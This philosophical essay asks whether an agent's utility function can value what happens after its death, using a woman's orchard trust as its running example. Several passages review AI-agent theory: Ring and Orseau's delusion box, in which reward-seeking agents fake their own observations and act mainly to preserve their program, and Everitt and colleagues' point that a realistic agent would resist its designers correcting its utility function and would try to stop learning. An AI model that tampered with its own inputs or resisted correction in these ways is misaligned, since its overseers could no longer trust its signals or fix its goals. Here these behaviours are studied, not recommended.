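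The theorem also cannot settle the dispute over authority, because Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function without showing that this function should be the standard. They acknowledge that this choice makes the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological. Their result for hedonistic agents is more useful here, because it shows what happens under the each-period rule when an agent can control its later preferences. If Ana followed the rule and could take a drug that made her delighted with any view at all, she would have a reason to take it and give up the orchard.

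A commenter in the *Delayed Gratification* thread describes what the imaginary paperclip machine would do if it learned that someone would replace its utility function within two years. If it could not prevent the change, it could build other paperclip machines, or put money in an account that would open only after it had made a certain number of paperclips. The commenter explains that the machine's goal is paperclips. If its goal were to satisfy "my utility function", whatever that happened to be, the definition would be circular and the goal would be empty. Ana's trust works like the extra machines, since it continues a project after she can no longer pursue it.

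### When there is no later function

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action includes a choice of the next utility function, so the agent always has one. This no longer holds if the agent can die, and Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, found that the question of an agent's mortality arises once the environment can alter its program. If Ana dies at step *k*, there is no uₖ₊₁ to put into the hedonistic total. The missing term is undefined rather than 0, just as an exam that nobody sits has no average mark.

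A sceptic who wants to judge each period by the person's preferences in that period therefore needs a further rule for periods in which the person has none. One option is to count those periods as 0, in which case selling the orchard scores 10 for Ana and the trust scores 8. Another is to keep using her last function until a new one replaces it, which raises the trust's score to 13 and leaves the sale at 10. A third is to use the preferences of whoever is alive in 2100, who may want the land for housing. All three options give the same values for every year of Ana's life, and the each-period rule gives no reason to choose one over another.

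One of Bricker's examples shows that leaving out the years after death is not neutral, even though the sceptic may say that it adds nothing to the total. A successful man learns that he has incurable cancer. He can die now, at fifty, or live one more year while he deteriorates physically and mentally. At every point in either life, he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 101. Adding up one rating for each year he is alive gives the longer life 51 × 100 = 5,100 and the shorter one 50 × 101 = 5,050. The longer life gets the higher total, although he never wants the final year, because being alive to give one more rating adds another 100. Bricker therefore rejects the total and takes the average over the man's life, which is 100 for the longer life and 101 for the shorter one.

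Other theories that consider the perspectives of different parts of a life also provide no perspective from after death. *Prudence and Justice* (2004) bases principles of prudence on an imagined agreement in which representatives speak for the parts of a person's life whose claims conflict. The year 2100 is not part of Ana's life, so it would have no representative. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses someone who would prefer being unmarried if they married, and married if they stayed single. In Bykvist's view, what counts is how you feel about a life when you are leading it, and nobody is leading Ana's life in 2100. Both theories are about prudence, and neither implies that Ana must treat the state of the orchard in 2100 as worth 0 when she decides what to do.

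A realistic agent doesn't have this gap, because it uses its current function to evaluate every later step. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover as having modified itself if it drives into a rock and damages its computer, since the damage changes its future policy. A realistic rover would judge the crash by its current function. The model can support Ana on whose function should be used to score outcomes. However, like Wyeth and Hutter's model, it defines utility over the agent's own actions and percepts, so her function needs a wider domain than the rover's.

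### Why should present preferences have priority?

An objector can accept all this and still ask why the present deserves special treatment. Ana's present function causes her choice, but that doesn't show she is right to ignore other preferences she has had or will have. The *Delayed Gratification* thread compares a future self to another person. If someone honestly enjoys steak, nobody else has a basis for forcing them to eat sushi, so why should a person's present tastes override those of their future self?

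The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this worry systematically in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that if you will have a reason to do something later, you already have a reason to prepare for it, because the present is only one time among others in your life. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by defending what he called the present-aim theory, on which people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their present aims. He argued that those who think it arbitrary to favour the present must also explain why it isn't arbitrary to favour themselves over everybody else. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), MacIntosh traces the idea behind the theory to David Hume, who held that desires determine which actions are rational for a person. Desires can change over time, just as they can differ between people.

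Pettigrew's examples suggest that the worry isn't limited to murder pills. In one, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He likes the idea, but he can't reverse the decision, and he knows that by then he will want the money to go to his children. No one has tampered with his mind, and his later preference is decent. Pettigrew asks whether someone in this position should follow the values they have now, those they will have when the effects are felt, those they hold for longest, or some mixture. He favours a weighted average of past, present and future values, and devotes the second part of the book to setting the weights.

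Everitt and colleagues describe a related drawback for their realistic agent. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If it starts out with a function that changes as it learns, it will have an incentive to make itself stop learning. A person who always decided by their present preferences might likewise refuse an education that would improve them.

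The worry has less force when the time evaluated falls after death. At ninety, Erik would rather stay at home than take the trip, and Fernando, once retired, would rather help his children than make the donation. But no Ana will exist in 2100 to want the orchard gone, so she has no later self to whom she could be fair by setting aside her present preference. Her heirs may well want the land, but they are other people, and a theory about how to weigh one person's changing preferences does not cover what she owes them.

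Some of the worry remains, because most people plan for the time after their death long before they die. Suppose Ana signs an irrevocable deed at thirty and lives to eighty. During those fifty years, her preferences about the orchard may conflict with the deed, even though the conflict is over what happens after her death. An ordinary will reduces the problem because she can change it. Ana makes the decision while alive in both cases, but a will lets her later preferences replace the ones she had at thirty.

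A person's earlier preferences can also conflict with his final ones. Bricker describes a man whose ruling ambition has always been to write a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. He finishes the book just as he contracts a deadly disease. His last act will be either to send the manuscript to a publisher or to leave it where nobody will ever find it. Then, after calm reflection, he discovers he no longer cares about fame and would prefer not to publish.

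To decide whether his earlier preferences still count, Bricker distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A diner who wants dessert at the start of a huge meal usually wants it only if they will still want it when it arrives. If they are full by then, the earlier desire gives them no reason to eat it. Bricker's ambition was not conditional in this way. If someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave the decision to an older self who had changed his mind, he would probably have said "definitely not!"

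The same distinction shows when death does cancel a preference. If Ana wanted the orchard to stand only as long as she went on wanting it, her wish would lapse when she died, and her utility function would place no value on the orchard's survival after that. But it would lapse because of a condition in the wish itself, and most people who write wills do not seem to attach such a condition.

Bricker's theory of prudence gives no priority to the present. It averages a person's preferences over every moment between birth and death, but those preferences rank whole possible worlds, including what happens after the person has died. His own example is a man who would like a rocket to take his ashes to the moon. Suppose the author preferred publication by 10 units for thirty-nine years and preferred to withhold the book by 10 units in the fortieth. Over those forty years, the average favours publication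 by 9.5 units. Bricker also describes a version that ignores past preferences, under which the author should leave the manuscript unpublished. Both versions use preferences the author held while alive to decide whether he will be famous after his death.

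## Does it matter that the agent will never observe the result?

Ana may have wishes for her orchard after she dies, but she will never find out what happens to it. Some people think this alone means that the trees' fate can't count in her decisions. A LessWrong commenter wrote that they did not expect to experience anything after death, so they would be unable to tell whether anything still existed. They argued that if nothing distinguishes two states, no fact about those states can affect a decision, and the states might as well be fictional. The commenter allowed a possible exception if people from the future could travel back in time.

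However, Ana can distinguish the states in thought, by describing one future with trees and another with stumps, even though she can't go and look. An expected-utility calculation needs only those descriptions and a probability for each, given what she does now.

The comparison with fiction also fails, because signing the trust deed makes the trees more likely to survive, whereas nothing Ana does affects whether Hamlet dies. If signing had no effect on the trees' chances, the orchard would add the same amount to both of her options (2.5 units, if the chance were 50 per cent), and she could ignore it. An agent can therefore ignore an event she can't influence, even if she can observe it, as an astronomer can observe a star exploding. Influence is easy to confuse with observation, perhaps because people can usually observe the things they influence. But Ana can influence the orchard even though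 she will never see it again.

A commenter under *The Domain of Your Utility Function* objected on more technical grounds that an agent has access only to its perceptions and internal state, so its utility function can accept only sense data as input. Someone who claims to value the state of the world must first reconstruct that state from perceptions. The commenter concluded that any utility function over world states that an agent can calculate is a function of perceptions. Since perception stops at death, this seems to imply that nobody could calculate a utility function with a posthumous term.

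### De Blanc's two diagrams

A perception-determined utility function depends only on what the agent perceives or feels. Pleasure minus pain is De Blanc's example, while the number of living humans doesn't qualify. His post answers an argument that every utility function must be perception-determined. According to this argument, the outside world can affect your decisions only through your mind, so a utility function can evaluate only your state of mind. When you choose between outcomes, you can therefore compare only the experiences you anticipate. If someone says they would die to save others, a defender of the argument replies that this person must expect enough satisfaction in their last moments to outweigh the rest of their life.

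De Blanc found this psychologically unrealistic, though he admitted he had no good reference for his suspicion that brains can't register so much joy so quickly. His main reply concerns the logic, which he illustrated with two diagrams of someone calculating expected utility. In both, a large box represents the person's mind at the time of the choice. It contains models of several possible futures, each with a small box for the person's mind in that future. In one diagram, the person calculates utility from the small boxes alone, while in the other they can use any feature of the modelled futures, such as how many people have ice cream cones.

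Suppose Ana is at her solicitor's desk, imagining the future in which she signs. Her model of that future includes her own last years, a funeral, the trustees and a row of trees in 2100. It also includes her predicted mind, but only until she dies. The argument is right that everything she uses in her calculation is in her present mind, but the modelled trees are there too. She can therefore give the whole future a number that depends partly on the trees. In De Blanc's view, the mistake is to confuse her present mind, which contains the whole model, with her predicted mind, which is only part of it.

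One reader objected that this does not refute utility functions determined by perception, since an agent could coherently care only about the number of paperclips in its own field of vision. That is true, but another reader pointed out that the post attacks only the mistaken inference that, because people can evaluate things only with their minds, they can care only about states of their minds.

In another LessWrong thread, a commenter denied that preferences are about the outside world. The commenter argued that a thermostat "prefers" only that its sensor reading match its setting, and that a person likewise compares one part of an internal model with another. An opponent replied that Newton's law of gravitation, written on a sheet of paper in a house on Earth, describes the Earth's orbit around the Sun. The commenter answered that the connection between the law and the orbit exists only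 in the reader's mind.

For decision theory, it is enough that Ana uses her model to pick an action, and that the model is accurate enough for the action to tend to produce the future she intended. We can apply the theory without settling what makes a thought about something. The thermostat has no model of the house, so it responds to a candle under its sensor just as it would to a warm room. Ana does have a model, and she would not accept a painting of her orchard as a substitute for the trees.

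### Perceptions as evidence and as the thing valued

The objection about sense data runs together two ways in which a calculation can depend on perceptions. Let *e* stand for everything Ana has perceived up to the moment of choice, and let o(h) stand for the complete sequence of her perceptions in history *h*, from birth to death. A perception-determined function has the form

u(h) = f(o(h))

Ana has the same sequence of perceptions in any two histories that are alike until she dies, so any function *f* of her perceptions assigns both histories the same number. Such a function can't include a term for what happens after her death.

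In the expected-utility formula, her perceptions appear in a different place, as the evidence *e*:

V(a | e) = Σₕ P(h | e, a) × u(h)

They affect only the probabilities, while *u* can still depend on the state of the orchard in 2100.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the trustees will keep their word, which makes the trust worth 12.5 units to her, while selling is worth 10. She then learns from a letter that one trustee once sold land he had promised to keep. She lowers the chance to 30 per cent, the value of the trust falls to 9.5, and she decides to sell. The sense data she got from reading the letter changed her mind, but the 3 units that the trust lost all come from trees that will stand or fall after her death. Similarly, a nurse uses a thermometer reading to work out a dose, but the aim is to treat the patient.

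The commenter was right about one thing. If Ana has fixed rules for forming beliefs, she can define a function that takes only her own perceptions and actions as inputs:

g(o, a) = Σₕ P(h | o, a) × u(h)

Here *o* and *a* are the complete sequences of her perceptions and actions. The function *g* gives each pair the probability-weighted average utility of the histories that fit it, and ranks her plans exactly as *u* does. Another commenter made the related point that an agent could do its forecasting inside the utility function.

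Ana still cares about the orchard under *g*. A life in which she has 8 units of comfort and signs the deed, with a 90 per cent chance that the trees survive, gets 12.5 from *g*. The same life with a 30 per cent chance gets 9.5. The trees affect these values through the probability that they survive. *g* gives one number to the life as a whole, while *u* gives a separate number to each future that might follow.

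Many models of artificial agents use utility functions determined by the agent's perceptions. As one of De Blanc's readers pointed out, researchers chose this assumption to prove theorems, not because they were confused. The theoretical agent AIXI maximises rewards that arrive with its observations, and Wyeth and Hutter note that it therefore doesn't represent decision-theoretic agents in general.

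### The delusion box

While an agent's perceptions are accurate, it may behave in much the same way whether it values the perceptions or the world. Ring and Orseau separated the two with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent receives only the altered version. They considered four kinds of agent:

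| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently |

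The reinforcement-learning agent has to learn whether such a box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and let *r* be the average reward that honest behaviour would earn, where the maximum is 1. The agent can expect a reward of at least *P* if it tries to use the box, and at most 1 − P(1 − r) if it doesn't. It will therefore start using the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if honest behaviour earns 0.5.

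The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence to use the box. Its utility halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. If it could fake the right observations in three steps but needed eight to produce them honestly, it would use the box once *P* exceeded 1/32. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

An agent can refuse the box without being concerned for the world. The knowledge-seeking agent refuses it because faked observations would teach it nothing. Its utility, too, depends only on its own record of actions and observations, and its learning will end when it dies.

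Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. In their simplified case, the program can be replaced only by a trivial one that always does the same thing, and the agent still receives true information alongside its faked reward. An ideal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is preserving its program. It already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose utility only by losing the program. Such an agent would try hard to postpone its death but would not care what happened afterwards.

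### Valuing the world through a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a utility function that would not lead an agent to delude itself. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the states of the model:

u(x) = Σ_z P(z | x, q) × w(x, z)

Here *x* is the agent's record of actions and observations, *q* is its model, *z* is a possible sequence of states of the environment, and *w* gives the utility of that sequence together with the record. This is the same kind of average as *g*. The agent can calculate it from its record, even though the utility depends on states that the agent may never observe.

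Hibbard took the idea from his own case. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged that they were reasonably happy, based on his model of the house rather than anything he could see. He could also watch a film without being deceived, because he used what he saw to update his picture of a make-believe world rather than the real one.

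To test the proposal, he described an environment with three true-or-false variables. They change according to a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly states the value of the third, which it can work out from what it saw one step earlier. It can also overwrite its own observations, but it would then miss the random errors and answer less accurately. The agent predicts this, so it leaves its observations alone.

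Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this only by examples and had not proved it for a broad class of agents. If the environment had no random errors, an agent that had learned the rule would no longer need to observe it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a utility function based on states of the world does not guarantee safety from self-delusion, because some such functions directly favour being deluded.

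Hibbard's agent wants accurate observations because they help it choose well later. Ana has the same reason to find out about her trustees before she signs. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will keep their word. The trust is then worth 10.5 to her and selling is worth 10, so she would choose the trust. If she could first learn from an infallible report what they would do, she would choose the trust and get 13 if they were honest, and sell and get 10 if they weren't. Her expected utility would rise from 10.5 to 11.5, so the report is worth 1 unit to her.

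Once she has signed an irrevocable deed, the same report is worth nothing to her, apart from any comfort or distress it brings, because it can no longer change what she does. A report from the year 2100 would be worthless to her for the same reason, so never receiving one does not reduce the value of the trust.

Hibbard's examples concern states of the environment while the agent is still operating. To represent Ana's preferences, the sequence *z* would have to continue beyond her last observation, and *w* would have to give weight to the later states. Neither change requires her to observe anything more. She needs only a model that predicts those states.

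### What people choose when they will never know

Several thought experiments test whether people value only their own perceptions. In one, from the discussion of *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, your best friend is deathly ill. If he takes Pill A, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died and never have contact with him again. If you take Pill B, he will die, but you will believe that he has recovered and is living on another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him.

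The commenter who devised the case assumed that readers would choose Pill A. Someone who valued only their future perceptions would prefer Pill B, which offers happier ones. The case separates wanting a friend to be well from wanting to believe that he is. One reader objected that hallucinations indistinguishable from the friend might be as conscious as he was, but then retracted the comment.

A similar case from another LessWrong thread avoids this problem. An all-powerful being offers you a choice between two futures. In one, your sister is living well on Mars but can never contact you. In the other, she is dead, and a chatbot that isn't conscious impersonates her in happy weekly chats. Either way, the being will erase your memory of the choice. The contributor would choose the living sister without hesitation, and because of the erasure, they could not be doing so to avoid years of guilt.

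De Blanc's readers also discussed whether you would kill a stranger for $100 if someone then made you forget it. Refusing is weaker evidence of a preference about the outcome, since people may refuse because they think murder is wrong. One commenter thought many people they knew would do it for $100,000, but few for $1,000. Even people who would accept only the larger sum give some weight to something besides their perceptions, since otherwise $100 would be enough when there is no risk of being caught.

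A commenter on Manfred's *Oh, mainstream philosophy* (2012) quoted two stories by the philosopher Shelly Kagan about a close friend who leaves on a spaceship. In the first, the ship will return in 100 years, after you have died, and you will lose radio contact 20 minutes after take-off. In the second, the ship explodes after 25 minutes and kills everyone on board. Kagan considers the explosion worse, although you lose your friend's company either way. If the radio goes silent after 20 minutes in both stories, you will never learn which one happened. In the version in The Jewish Chronicle's *Is death bad?*, the ship explodes on take-off, so people on the ground might see it, and the story no longer tests a preference about something people can't detect.

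Kagan used the stories to argue that death is bad for the person who dies, not only for the people left behind. The commenter who quoted him thought the explosion was also worse for the person on the ground, even if they never found out, because their own utility function covered states of the world and not just their sensory inputs. When someone asked how it was worse for them, the commenter said that they valued a universe with their friend in it more than one without her. That preference explains why they would choose to save the friend, but it doesn't show that her death would harm them.

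In all of these cases, the chooser is alive when the unobserved event happens. The cases show that an event can matter to someone who never observes it, but they don't test preferences about the time after death. A LessWrong contributor suggested a case that does, insisting that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life on the condition that someone would torture their family one minute after they died. A chooser with an alive-only function should accept even $1 a year if the bargain caused them no distress, because the torture would happen only after their death.

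But the bargain probably would distress the chooser, who would spend years knowing what was coming, and $1,000 a year might not make up for the dread. Erasing their memory of the agreement, as in the case of the sister on Mars, would rule out dread as the reason for refusing. A sceptic could still say that the chooser refuses because the thought of accepting feels bad at that moment, and could say the same about the other cases.

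The best-known case of this kind is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. You could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick thought we would have reasons to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely to have the experience of these things.

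Someone who refuses to enter the experience machine because they want to write a real novel has a preference that a perception-determined function can't represent. A person might instead refuse because they are attached to their existing life or doubt that the machine will work. Someone who accepts may have a perception-determined function, and isn't being inconsistent. The choice also doesn't test preferences about what happens after death, since a person could want to write a real novel without caring whether anyone read it after they died.

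### Forecasts without feedback

One LessWrong commenter wanted their friends to actually like and respect them, and accepted that they would never really know their own utility because their friends might be pretending. Ana will never really know her own utility either, because she won't find out which of her two futures came about.

It matters that Ana will never observe the result, because she gets no feedback on her forecasts. A meteorologist who forecasts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can correct a method that often fails. Ana will never learn whether she was right to give her trustees a 90 per cent chance. She can test her general method by looking at what happened to other people's trusts after their founders died, but the trusts of the last century may be a poor guide to the next one. She may also believe in her trustees because it comforts her, and nothing that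 happens after her death can correct her.

Valuing the right thing does not protect an agent from such mistakes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Similarly, Ana could love her orchard and mistakenly leave it to people who will cut it down.

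Suppose Ana gives the trustees a 90 per cent chance when the evidence supports only 30 per cent. She chooses the trust, which on that evidence is worth 9.5, over a sale worth 10, so she loses half a unit through overconfidence. This is a mistake only if the trees count, because under an alive-only function she would lose nothing from a bad forecast about the trustees. A critic who tells Ana that she is likely to misjudge the next century gives her a reason to investigate further or lower her confidence, not to value the trees at zero.

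Ana also has to specify what she wants. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer describes the things that matter, and the agent matches the description to something in its model. That match may fail or change as the agent learns. If disease kills Ana's apple trees in 2060 and the trustees plant walnuts, she will not be there to say whether the walnuts still count as her orchard. She can write instructions for such cases, or leave the trustees to judge what she would have wanted.

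Sometimes Ana may not be able to give a probability at all. Wyeth and Hutter examine a rule for agents whose hypotheses leave some probability unassigned. The rule distributes the missing probability in whichever way gives the lowest expected utility. Suppose Ana's evidence supports a 30 per cent chance that the trustees will keep their word and a 20 per cent chance that they won't, and leaves the other 50 per cent unassigned. The rule adds the whole 50 per cent to the chance of a broken promise, which makes the trust worth 9.5, so she should sell. If the 50 per cent were added to the chance of a kept promise instead, the trust would be worth 12 and she should sign. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism, so Ana has to decide how cautious to be about a future that she can't check.

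## Is concern for the time after death really concern for something felt during life?

People who provide for the time after their death may do so for a benefit they get while they are alive. On this reductive view, Ana sets up her trust for the peace of mind it brings her, and the trees matter to her only as a means to it. If the view is right, a utility function could still have a posthumous term, but no one's actually does.

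Bob, who was wary of his own "warm fuzzies", could say that warm fuzzies are all Ana gets. The 2020 blog post *Do you care about your legacy?* takes a similar view of people who pay for libraries and university buildings that bear their names. It says that thinking about their legacy may make these people feel good while they are alive, but will do them no good after they die.

It is hard to tell from Ana's behaviour whether this is true of her. Suppose the trust gives her 8 units of comfort, as before, plus contentment that grows with her confidence that the trees will survive, reaching 5 units at complete confidence. If her confidence is q, the trust is worth 8 + 5q to her in feelings alone. When she valued the trees for their own sake, it was worth 8 + 5p, where p was the probability she gave to their survival. Her confidence is that probability, so p and q are equal. On either account,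 she will choose the trust over the sale whenever that probability is above 0.4.

The accounts imply different choices when something would change her confidence without changing the trees' chances. Suppose she thinks the trees have a 60 per cent chance of surviving. A hypnotist offers to make her certain that they will survive, and to make her forget the session, for a fee that would reduce her comfort by 1 unit. If she wants only to feel content, she should pay, because her contentment would rise from 3 units to 5. If she wants only the trees to survive, she would be giving up 1 unit of comfort for nothing. The choice between two pills for a dying friend tested the same thing, but few real decisions separate belief from fact so clearly.

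### Feelings as goals and feelings as causes

In the thread's paperclip exchange, a critic told Bob's player that nothing after a death can be a means to anything before it. The player had also said that a mortal paperclip machine would want the number of paperclips to keep rising after its destruction, and would plan for this. As the critic pointed out, such a machine cares directly about what happens after it is destroyed.

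But before she dies, Ana signs the deed and comes to believe that it will work. Bob can answer that signing the deed or believing in it could be a means to her contentment, even though the trees' survival after her death can't be.

Even if a feeling leads Ana to sign, that feeling may not be what she wants. If she signs because she expects it to make her content, contentment is her goal. But if she signs because the thought of the trees standing pleases her now, the pleasure is part of how her preference works, and the preference is about the trees. Similarly, a hungry man may find the thought of bread pleasant, but he wants the bread. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against confusing a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure.

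The same distinction helps with the case where people are offered a yearly income in return for their family's torture after their death, and would forget the bargain once they accepted. The sceptic claims they would refuse because accepting feels bad at that moment. The bad feeling may cause the refusal, but they are still objecting to the torture. If the sceptic means that they refuse *in order to* avoid the feeling, then they are making a strange trade, giving up an income for life to escape a few minutes of discomfort that they would soon forget.

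### Lucretius's spectator

An older version of the reductive view treats concern for the time after death as a mistake about who will be there to feel anything. The Roman poet Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura* (translated by William Ellery Leonard in 1916), describes a man who grieves because his body will rot, burn or be eaten by wild animals. The man denies that he will feel anything after death, but when he pictures the animals tearing at his corpse, he imagines himself standing beside it and attributes his own feelings to it. He forgets that no second self will be alive to mourn the first.

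Lucretius supports this diagnosis by comparing the fates that people dread with those they accept. He cannot see why, if it is bad for a dead man to be torn apart by animals, it isn't also bad for him to roast on a pyre, suffocate in honey or grow stiff on a cold slab. People who fear only the animals can't be thinking clearly about what a corpse undergoes.

The diagnosis probably fits some wishes, such as wanting a grave with a pleasant view. Ana could check whether it fits hers by picturing the orchard in 2100 with nobody watching and asking whether she still prefers trees to stumps. If she had been imagining herself walking among the trees, her preference might fade. But a father who worries that his son will inherit his debts needn't imagine himself as a witness, because he is worried about what his son, who will still be alive, will go through.

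### Epicurus's will

Lucretius was a follower of Epicurus, who taught that everything good or bad for a person lies in what they perceive, so death is nothing to us. Yet Epicurus left a detailed will, preserved in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (edited by R. D. Hicks in 1925), in which he provided for the children of his friend Metrodorus. Epicurus's heirs were to support Metrodorus's daughter and arrange her marriage when she came of age, as long as she obeyed Hermarchus, a member of Epicurus's school. If Hermarchus died before the children grew up, the heirs were to meet the children's needs from the money Epicurus had left.

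Cicero, in *De Finibus*, quotes a letter that Epicurus wrote to Hermarchus on the last day of his life. Epicurus says that the pain in his bladder and bowels could not be worse, but that his joy in remembering his philosophical discoveries balances it. He then asks Hermarchus to protect Metrodorus's children. Cicero admires this request and takes it to prove that Epicurus's goodness did not depend on any reward of pleasure, despite his philosophy. But he criticizes Epicurus's will, in which Epicurus orders a yearly celebration of his birthday and a banquet on the twentieth of every month in memory of himself and Metrodorus. Cicero asks why a man who taught that nothing after death concerns us should plan so carefully for celebrations after his own death.

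James Warren's *Epicurus' Dying Wishes* considers how an Epicurean might answer. Some clauses in Epicurus' will have a legal explanation. Hermarchus was not an Athenian citizen and could not inherit property, so Epicurus left his estate to two citizens on condition that they let the school keep its garden. This explains why someone who wanted the school to continue would need a will, but not why an Epicurean would want it to continue after his death.

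A better defence distinguishes an event from the prospect of it. An Epicurean must deny that events after his death can benefit him, but he can accept that the prospect of them benefits him now. Warren quotes a modern writer, Callahan, who defends the law of wills in this way. She argues that harm to the dead is a fiction, but that keeping this fiction in the law greatly comforts the living.

Warren's main reply is that enjoying a thought is different from trying to make it come true. Epicurus could have enjoyed pleasant thoughts about Metrodorus's children without a legal document. He also seems to have gone to unusual trouble to keep his will safe, since he deposited a copy, or a related bequest, in the Metroon, the state archive of Athens. Warren knows of no other private individual who used the archive for such a purpose. That effort makes sense only if it mattered to Epicurus that his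 instructions took effect.

Warren also argues that Epicurus's own case against fearing death rules out this kind of comfort. Epicurus taught that if something will not hurt when it comes, it should not distress us beforehand. In Warren's illustration, a patient who knows that an anaesthetic will make tomorrow's dental treatment painless has no reason to dread it today. By the same reasoning, if an event will bring us no pleasure when it comes, it should not please us beforehand. An Epicurean who dismisses distress about the time after his death as "empty" would therefore have to dismiss the comfort too.

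### The pleasure of hope

Warren repeated the first of these arguments in his book *Facing Death*, and *Epicurean Wills, Empty Hopes, and the Problem of Post Mortem Concern* (2016) replies to it on behalf of Epicurean will-writers. People can daydream about anything, but they can hope only for what they think possible. Hope also tends to be more pleasant when the outcome seems likely, and doubt can turn it into anxiety. Someone who hopes that their children will prosper, and who cares about their own pleasure, therefore has a reason to write a will, which can make that outcome more likely in a way that daydreaming can't.

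The 2016 paper uses the example of a cricket fan to answer the objection that people hope only for things they expect to enjoy. The fan hopes for a convincing win, although he knows he will lose interest as soon as the match is over. He can enjoy hoping without expecting to enjoy the result, so an Epicurean could presumably do the same.

The paper also disputes that such a hope would be empty in Epicurus's sense. On one reading of Epicurus, a belief is empty only if it is both false and harmful. The fear of death is painful and, according to Lucretius, makes people greedy and cowardly, so an Epicurean has reason to get rid of it. A parent's hope may involve the false idea that the children's prosperity will be good for the parent, but it is usually pleasant, and an Epicurean has no reason to give up a pleasant mistake that does no harm.

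However, a parent who grew used to thinking that events after death mattered to them might begin to fear death again, which could be harmful. In reply, the paper cites Philodemus, a later Epicurean, who considered concern for the people we leave behind natural. He wrote that the thought of leaving parents, children or a wife in hardship brings even a sensible man to tears. Suppressing such a deep concern might be more disturbing than living with it.

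This accounts for will-writing better than the daydream does, and it gives Bob a good explanation of why people who want peace of mind hire lawyers. People usually can't simply decide to feel confident, so the easiest way for Ana to feel sure about her orchard is to give it real protection. But on this account, she should be just as happy with the hypnotist if he cost less and reassured her equally well. The paper admits that staying hopeful isn't why most people provide for their children, and that a child might prefer a parent who was thinking about the child.

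The account also begins with a parent who already hopes the children will do well. It can explain why such a parent writes a will, but not why the parent should hope for these particular children to prosper.

### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, made a general argument of this kind in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), against the view that everyone acts only for their own pleasure. Butler pointed out that eating gives us pleasure and swallowing a stone does not, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of getting what we want depends on our wanting it, so the wanting can't itself be a desire for that pleasure.

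Ana's contentment seems to work the same way. She is pleased if her solicitor assures her that the orchard will survive, but she would feel nothing if he told her the same about a stranger's garage. The obvious explanation is that she wants the orchard to survive and does not care whether the garage does. Her peace of mind about the orchard is therefore poor evidence that she cares only about peace of mind.

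Some pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. The smell of bread can please someone who wasn't hungry, and a solicitor's compliments might please Ana even if she didn't care about trees. Her satisfaction might also depend on a different desire, such as a desire to think of herself as generous. Butler's argument shows that she wants something other than the satisfaction, but it doesn't show that what she wants would happen after her death.

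The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a further difficulty in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992). A person can't enjoy satisfying an appetite for food without having the appetite, but they might have it only because they want pleasure. Similarly, Ana might have taken up an interest in the orchard's future because old people who care about something beyond themselves tend to be happier. Her desire for the trees to survive would then be real and would explain her satisfaction, but she would have it only as a means to her own happiness.

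If so, she should be willing to drop the desire when it stops making her happy. Suppose she reads that the trees have a fungus, and worrying about it makes her miserable. If she had taken up the orchard only for her own happiness, she would try to lose interest in it, whereas if she cared about the trees, she might try to cure the fungus and accept the misery. An interest that began as a hobby can still turn into a final preference, as when people join a choir for the company and end up caring about the music.

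An evolutionary explanation of people's concern would not make it instrumental either. The 2020 blog post suggests that a good reputation after death may help a person's surviving spouse and children, so some concern for it may result from kin selection, in which evolution favours traits that help relatives. But that would explain why people have the concern, not what they are concerned about, just as parents can love their children without having any views about genes.

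### What savings can show

These arguments leave open how many people actually want something to happen after their death, and how much they would pay for it. Economists have looked for the answer in what people do with their money. Their standard tool is the life-cycle model, in which a person spreads their spending over a lifetime of uncertain length. Menahem Yaari included bequests in the model in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). In a version that counts in years, the person chooses the plan with the highest value of

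U = Σₜ βᵗ × [Sₜ × u(cₜ) + Dₜ × v(wₜ)]

Here Sₜ is the probability of being alive in year t, and u(cₜ) is the utility of spending cₜ in that year. Dₜ is the probability of dying in year t, and v(wₜ) is the utility of leaving wealth wₜ. The factor β discounts later years. For someone who doesn't care about leaving money, v is 0 at every level of wealth.

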